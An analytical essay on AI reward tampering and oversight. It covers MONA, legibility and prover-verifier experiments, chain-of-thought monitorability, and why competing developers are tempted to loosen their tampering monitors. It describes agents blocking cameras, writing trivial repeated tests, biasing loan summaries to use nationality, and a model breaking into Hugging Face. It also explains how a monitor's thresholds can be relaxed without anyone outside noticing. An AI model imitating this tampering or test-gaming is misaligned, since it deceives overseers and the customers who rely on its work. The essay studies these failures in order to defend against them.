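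A developer could easily miss that the vault protects fewer diamonds when the system switches from fog to locks, because two other figures look better. Flagged runs fall from more than 28 in 100 to fewer than two, and accepted successes rise from 66.5 to 78.4.

A penalty makes the pressure stronger. If each flagged success loses the system 1 point instead of earning nothing, the locks earn 76.8 points and the fog plan only 38. Under screening, which leaves out flagged runs, training still favours the fog plan, because it succeeds in 93% of the remaining runs and the locks in 80%. The developer would have to weigh this advantage against the weaker protection that screening gave in some of the coding experiments.

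The pressure can also improve a plan. Suppose the system puts a camera inside the compartment, which slows the mechanism and lowers the success rate to 93% but reduces the share of successes that are flagged to 5%. This version earns about 88, more than either original plan, and the owner loses only seven diamonds in 100 break-ins. But training can find it only if the system happens to try it. If every useful plan is hard to clear of suspected tampering and flags carry a penalty, the system may settle on doing nothing.

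### Approval in place of later rewards

Researchers do not seem to have measured this effect of the conservative rule directly. In the closest experiments, they train a system to win an overseer's approval, or to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. They measure related downsides, and the downside of the rule itself could be larger or smaller.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method based on approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" because the training optimizes only one step ahead, while the overseer considers what may happen further ahead.

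Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent credit for everything that follows an action. At step *i*, it favours the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for the current step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with a single term:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

Here *A*ᵢ is the overseer's approval, a score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without seeing how the action turns out.

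An agent normally benefits from tampering over several steps because an early step makes a later reward possible. Suppose an agent covers a camera at step 3 so that it can collect a false reward at step 10. Under MONA, the reward at step 10 gives the agent no credit for what it did at step 3, so covering the camera would have to earn the overseer's approval on its own merits. An overseer who sees no benefit in the move has no reason to approve it, even if they don't recognise it as tampering.

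An honest step loses credit in the same way if the overseer can't see its benefit. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The fog plan could also lose credit if the overseer saw no reason to fill the room with fog. An overseer that understood the plan might approve it in advance, even though an adjudicator looking at 90 seconds of white footage would later have doubts. A plan that is easy to understand beforehand but hard to verify afterwards can therefore earn credit under MONA and still be penalised by the conservative rule.

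An agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer, because many people can recognise a good move they wouldn't have found themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the position each action leads to, and training works perfectly, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

MONA has no effect on tampering that takes only one step, such as writing the expected answers straight into a program. The agent also gains by misleading the overseer about the step being judged. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for systems whose tampering people can no longer detect. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think developers should improve monitoring first.

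### Blocking the camera

The team tested MONA on sensor tampering in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The run ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

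If the honest route takes 8 steps and tampering takes 20, the honest agent receives a reward of 0.92 and the tampering agent 1.80. An agent that plans over the whole run will therefore block the camera. Under MONA, moving a box in front of the camera immediately reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 and receives little approval, since it doesn't help the agent finish the intended task.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original team's released data. Under ordinary training, the agent tampered in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never tampered and did the intended task in 99.9% of runs. The researchers could supply perfect approval because they had already computed the best honest way to play. They also started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed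 this behavior.

Real overseers make mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval scores, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do the task well, and planning further ahead made tampering more likely. Even with large errors, they still found a planning distance at which the agent did well without tampering.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to tampering, and the approval score was the difference between the estimates. In the best run, the agent never tampered but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

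This looks like a very large sacrifice of performance for safety, but the run was far too short to measure it. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the set-ups had only one run. An agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of actions needed to tamper. Heath acknowledges that the approval signal may have been too weak to teach anything, and that longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the tampering back. Heath concludes that the main problem now is to build learned overseers that have enough foresight to be useful but don't create new opportunities for reward hacking.

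### How much the overseer has to understand

A developer can lose fewer good plans by changing how the overseer decides what to approve. In the strictest version Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task alone. The researchers think this is probably too conservative, because people can judge many plans they couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful the action is if the agent continues from there.

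An overseer who still can't judge the plan could commission a research team or open a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the plan will work. This allows more unusual plans, but people who bet on a high score don't care whether the agent earns it honestly, so a market may favour an action that sets up successful tampering.

The overseer could also try the action and see what happens, but this can undo the protection. In one of the team's experiments, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to approve them. The developers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, but the scoring rewarded decisions that depended on it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationality in a more negative tone and then based its decisions on that tone. Ordinary MONA prevented this. When the researchers scored each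 summary by the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading it, the biased summaries returned.

An adjudicator applying the conservative rule to a proposed plan faces the same choice. They can demand an explanation they could act on themselves, or accept one they can understand but not act on. The stricter demand will exclude many more good plans.

### The legibility tax

Experiments on mathematics measure more clearly what is lost when work has to be easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a team at OpenAI studied legibility, meaning how easily a reader can understand a solution and spot its errors. The team first trained a model to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, with no reward for clarity. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible.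 People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The team then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earned reward for convincing but incorrect ones, which then became training examples for the next verifier. After several rounds, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the model had been before any of this training, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the earlier ones.

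*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. This difference is called the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver, trained only for correct answers, solves the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver reached 57.0% accuracy alone and 56.9% with the translator, which kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single model trained with the 2024 method reached 22.3%.

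These results are encouraging, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. If so, some of the tax comes from using the same text for both reasoning and explanation, and a developer can easily avoid that part.

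Translation helps much less when the doubt comes from missing evidence. A reader can check a rewritten proof without knowing how the solver found it. But even a clear account of the fog plan wouldn't show that the real diamond stayed in the compartment. Showing that takes new evidence, such as footage from the extra camera.

Training a system to satisfy a checker also creates pressure to produce plans that only look clear. When the OpenAI team rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover could learn to score highly with answers that were mostly wrong. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the later rounds, while those with a hundredth resisted every tested attack after the first round. A weak adjudicator is therefore easier to fool with plans that only seem simple. It also fails honest plans more often because it can't follow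 them.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and monitors check this text for signs of tampering. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures the text's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same result). Several frontier models of the time did well on both measures.

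Rewarding readability can slightly reduce a model's performance. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model that increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. A reward for keeping to one language stopped this. The model then did about as well as before on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. The improvement was only modest, though, because text in one language can still be incomplete or dishonest.

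More accurate models may also write reasoning that is less useful to other models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of each piece and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. A model's accuracy had a fairly weak negative correlation (−0.39) with the usefulness of its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking, which was 70% accurate, ranked first, though its reasoning was long and repetitive.

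A comparison between different models can't show what would happen if a developer made one of them more legible. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the relationship between ability and monitorability as weak and variable. In one small model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks. In another, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding. Readable reasoning therefore need not come with a large loss of ability, but developers can't count on it to come with better performance. The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on its Astra model, which found that the model's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did.

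### When a lower score is not a loss

Some of the performance that a safer method gives up is only apparent. In another MONA experiment, an agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged.

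The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. A developer who looked only at the measured reward would have mistaken this improvement for a loss of performance caused by the safety method. The loan experiment shows the same thing more exactly. The best possible score without using nationality was 0.4, and MONA roughly reached it. The other agent scored higher by breaking the rule against using nationality.

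Checkable work is also easier to reuse. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, a weaker model could most often finish the job from the highest-ranked reasoning. Developers can use such text to train smaller models. A programmer who can follow a repair to payment software can adapt it when the tax rules change, but a slightly faster repair that nobody understands may have to be rewritten.

Even a real loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if readers catch more of the mistakes. Take 100 problems and the two accuracies from the 2024 experiment. The less legible model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and suppose the reader catches none of the errors. The legible model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and suppose the reader catches 36 of those and never rejects a right answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and an undetected error costs *c*, the totals are

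less legible model: 80 − 20*c*

legible model: 60 − 4*c*.

The legible model is better once an undetected error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the reader can also correct the 36 errors they catch, they end up with 96 right answers, and the legibility tax becomes the time spent on corrections.

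## Competition between developers and the temptation to relax the rule

A developer that requires checkable work has to compete with developers that may not require it. A rival that accepts doubtful outcomes can train faster, report higher scores and sell a system that attempts more tasks.

### How the costs reach a developer

Discarded runs slow down training. The most sensitive coding probe that Wong and colleagues tried wrongly flagged nearly 40% of honest answers. A developer who discarded every flagged answer would have to generate about two-thirds more answers to keep the same number of honest ones. Staff would also need about 227 hours to review the 680 of 10,000 runs that the monitor flagged in the earlier example, at 20 minutes each.

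The monitor also uses computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI described new classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that they add roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs. A developer with a fixed budget would then have about 17% less computing power for the training itself. OpenAI requires the classifiers for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They check for many kinds of misbehaviour, so guarding against tampering accounts for only part of the extra computing power.

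Customers see other drawbacks directly. A system that has learned to avoid penalties may give up on the hard jobs they most want done. Strict scoring also makes a model look worse in published comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours under strict scoring and more than 270 hours without it.

### What makes a safe method competitive

Christiano and colleagues call a solution competitive if it needs only slightly more computation than training the "unaligned benchmark", the system a developer would build without the safeguard. A developer who uses the safeguard should get nearly the same performance on the same budget.

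They illustrate the difficulty with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A more powerful version might predict very well, but a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost much more to train. A developer who insisted on the explanation would then fall behind one who settled for good predictions.

People could avoid the SmartVault's problem by not building systems that choose plans nobody can understand. But Christiano and colleagues worried that such systems might be very effective. Developers would then have strong incentives to build them, and someone might deploy them despite the risks.

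Christiano returned to this worry in the Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms. If nobody can tell tampering from honest success inside a predictor, methods such as debate may still fail safely, producing weaker systems rather than ones that tamper. But he warned that large enough competitiveness problems "may be catastrophic without coordination", presumably because people would use the stronger, less safe systems instead. The conservative rule has the same limitation, since an adjudicator who rejects a dangerous plan protects only one vault, and a rival can sell the same kind of plan to another vault's owner.

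The gap may stay manageable for some time. Christiano thought that even in fairly pessimistic cases, developers might be able to overcome these problems for a long period, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability.

### Two developers and their thresholds

Suppose two developers sell coding agents, with payoffs invented for illustration. A strict developer fails an outcome if the probability of tampering is above 1%, and a loose one only if it is above 20%. If both use the same threshold, they share the market equally and each earns 10, before any harm from missed tampering. If only one is loose, it takes business worth 5 from the other because its agent completes more tasks. Each loose developer also causes failures that cost both companies 3 apiece, since customers come to distrust coding agents in general.

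| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| **A is loose** | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns 2 more by loosening the rule, regardless of what B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore loosen it and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 10 each by staying strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because A takes 5 units from B by loosening but suffers only 3 of the 6 units of harm this causes, and B suffers the rest.

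The result changes if missed tampering does enough extra harm to the developer responsible. Suppose a developer that loosens the rule also has to pay 3 in refunds and emergency repairs. A would then earn 9 by loosening alone, compared with 10 if both stayed strict. If B had already loosened, A would earn 1 by loosening too and 2 by staying strict. Any extra loss above 2 is enough to keep both developers strict. But if customers trace a fault to its source only half the time, the loss when they do trace it has to be above 4.

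An outside body could get the same result by setting one threshold for both developers and fining violations. If its audits catch a loose developer half the time, the fine also has to be above 4. The body has to cover both developers, because if it can't regulate B, A earns 2 and B earns 12. It could also choose a bad threshold. For example, if it required both developers to fail anything with a 0.1% chance of tampering, neither would lose business to the other, but their customers might lose a lot of useful work.

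The developers might manage without an outside body if they compete repeatedly and can see each other's thresholds. Suppose B promises to stay strict until A loosens, and then stay loose permanently. If A loosens, it gains 2 in the first round and loses 6 in every later one. Loosening would benefit A only if it valued each round at less than a quarter of the one before. But if B can't see A's threshold, A can keep collecting the extra 2.

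### What companies have done under pressure

The nearest evidence from real companies is their policies on dangerous models, which show how developers respond when they expect rivals to be less careful. These policies are only an analogy, because they cover whether to train or release a model, not how to judge a suspicious test result.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, in April 2025. *Updating our preparedness framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

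On paper, at least, these conditions stop OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company. The clause was still in the framework that OpenAI applied in September 2026, when the company's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic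 and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it loosened its commitment because of competition it expected.

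Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

One of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry resembles the conservative rule. It covers AI systems that can automate AI research, which might produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic recommends that developers then use very high standards of evidence and carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Its own plans for this stage include keeping logs of all critical development work, testing its models' behaviour and having an outside expert review its reports. So the company plans to look for manipulation, but it hasn't unconditionally promised to meet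 the standards of evidence it recommends.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for AI companies to trust one another and coordinate. The two-developer example supports that concern, since B's promise to stay strict gives A little reason to do the same if B can withdraw it when competition gets harder.

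Companies also tightened their standards in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that stricter safety requirements slow the company's releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It adds that OpenAI doesn't know what standards its rivals use, and argues that shared standards would protect cautious developers. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

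These companies were willing to give up some business for safety, at least temporarily. But they acted during a surge of public concern about AI, when a visible pause could also help a company's reputation. A strict tampering threshold would bring much less public credit, because hardly anyone outside the company would know about it.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. A model must fail a task that it can't complete without breaking one of the code's rules, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Digital Trends describes this as accepting a narrower and safer system in return for staying in control.

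Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that neither the businesses that deploy the models nor their users can override the requirements for human control. A customer therefore couldn't pay Microsoft for a version more willing to break those rules. The draft does recognise that models can be too cautious, and tells them to weigh the risk of enabling harm against the risk of refusing legitimate requests, considering how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be. This is similar to the reasoning behind the break-even formula.

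The draft applies to the model's own decisions, whereas the conservative rule applies to an adjudicator's decision afterwards. If a coding agent can't pass a test honestly, Microsoft would want it to stop rather than get round the rules. An agent that did this reliably would leave fewer suspicious outcomes to judge, but it would score lower than one that secretly rewrote the test, unless the evaluator noticed. Microsoft's approach and the conservative rule therefore depend on each other to some extent.

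Microsoft has not yet shown that it will bear the commercial cost. At publication, it had not used the draft to train any models, and ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that a revised version will guide development from 2027. In the public consultation, Microsoft asked how developers can keep accelerating progress while maintaining the necessary safety constraints.

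### Loosening without an announcement

Newspapers reported it when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but a developer can change a tampering monitor's settings without anyone outside the company noticing.

The simplest way to relax the rule is to raise the score at which the monitor flags a run. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 runs, 200 of which involve tampering, and adds a looser setting with invented error rates.

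| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 95% | 60% |
| **False-positive rate** | 5% | 1% |
| **Runs flagged** | 680 | 218 |
| **Honest runs flagged** | 490 | 98 |
| **Tampered runs accepted** | 10 | 80 |

Under the looser setting, the share of flagged runs falls from 6.8% to 2.2%. A developer could present this as better behaviour by the model, although the model hasn't changed and eight times as many tampered runs get through. The looser setting could still be reasonable if misses turned out to be much less harmful than the developer feared. In that case the developer could publish the change and the reason for it.

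A developer can also narrow the definition of tampering. In Gomez's experiment, agents edited tests in 95 runs, ten of which were false passes. A company that switched from counting all 95 runs to counting only the ten false passes would appear to have reduced tampering by almost 90%, although the agents' behaviour was the same.

The effect of reviewing fewer runs depends on how the unreviewed ones are counted. METR's reviewers examined 27 flagged runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and confirmed 14 as reward hacking. If they had examined a random half and accepted the rest, they would probably have confirmed about seven. Under the conservative rule, an unreviewed flag should count as a failure, so with fewer reviewers, more honest runs are counted as failures. A developer with a small review budget therefore has a strong reason to reverse the default and accept flagged runs that nobody has reviewed.

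### What error rates and audits would reveal

A developer could make these changes visible by regularly publishing its monitor's recall and false-positive rate on a fixed set of runs with known answers. If both rates fall together, the developer has probably raised the threshold. An improved monitor would catch more tampering without flagging more honest work.

Error rates alone wouldn't show that a developer had narrowed its definition of tampering. If a monitor flags only the ten false passes in Gomez's experiment, its recall is 100% when only those count as tampering, but about 11% when all 95 edits count. The developer therefore has to publish its definition too, and apply the old one alongside the new one for a while. It would also have to report how many flags people examined and what happened to the others, so that a cut in reviews would be visible.

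An outside auditor can check whether the published figures are accurate. In 1,000 accepted runs from the example above, the auditor should find about one tampered run under the strict setting and about eight under the loose one. This takes a lot of work because tampering is rare among accepted runs. An easier test is to add 100 runs with known tampering to the developer's normal stream. The strict monitor should flag about 95 of them and the loose one about 60.

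Planted runs, though, can contain only kinds of tampering the auditor already knows about, and a developer that recognises them can treat them more carefully than its other runs. Auditors who rely on the same AI judge as the developer will also tend to miss the same cases. Auditors should therefore choose some runs at random and have people examine them with the full record.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent people with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation on frontier AI include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. These arrangements address AI risk generally, but an embedded evaluator could also see whether a company had relaxed its tampering monitor just before an important release.

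Even with audits, the developer still controls the standard unless somebody else can reject it. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. It suggests that, until then, auditors and standards organisations could do some of this work through voluntary arrangements. In the two-developer example, a voluntary arrangement would help only while both companies stayed in it.

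### Customers also pay for undetected cheating

Customers may not prefer a developer with a looser rule, because a customer who buys a faked repair has to deal with the bug later. The case for expecting a race to the bottom assumes that customers do prefer such a developer.

Suppose a company orders 100 software repairs. The agent does 90 of them properly and fakes the other ten. A loose developer delivers all 100. A strict developer catches the ten fakes and also wrongly rejects five good repairs, so it delivers 85. If a good repair is worth 1 and an undetected fake costs the customer *c*, the customer gets

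loose developer: 90 − 10*c*

strict developer: 85.

The strict developer offers better value if a fake costs more than half the value of a good repair. For payment software, where a hidden fault could corrupt accounts for weeks, a fake may cost many times more than that. But the result depends heavily on the rule's accuracy. If the strict developer wrongly rejected 45 good repairs instead of five, a fake would have to cost more than 4.5 times the value of a good repair.

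An accurate rule may even improve the product, as exact labels did in Wong and colleagues' first coding experiments. But developers don't have exact labels for most real work.

Missed misbehaviour can also set back the developer itself. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company later paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. The delay can't be attributed to missed tampering alone, because the break-in was not a faked measurement and OpenAI was also responding to new evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Still, a developer that skips monitoring to save computing power may later lose more than it saved.

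Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is also real. In the two-developer example, staying strict would be the better choice if it attracted staff and customers worth more than 2.

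Recruits and customers can reward developers only for what they can see. A large bank could run its own secret tests on repairs from two developers and buy from whichever cheats less. A small shop that buys the same software probably can't do this, and may not discover a faked repair until long after paying for it.
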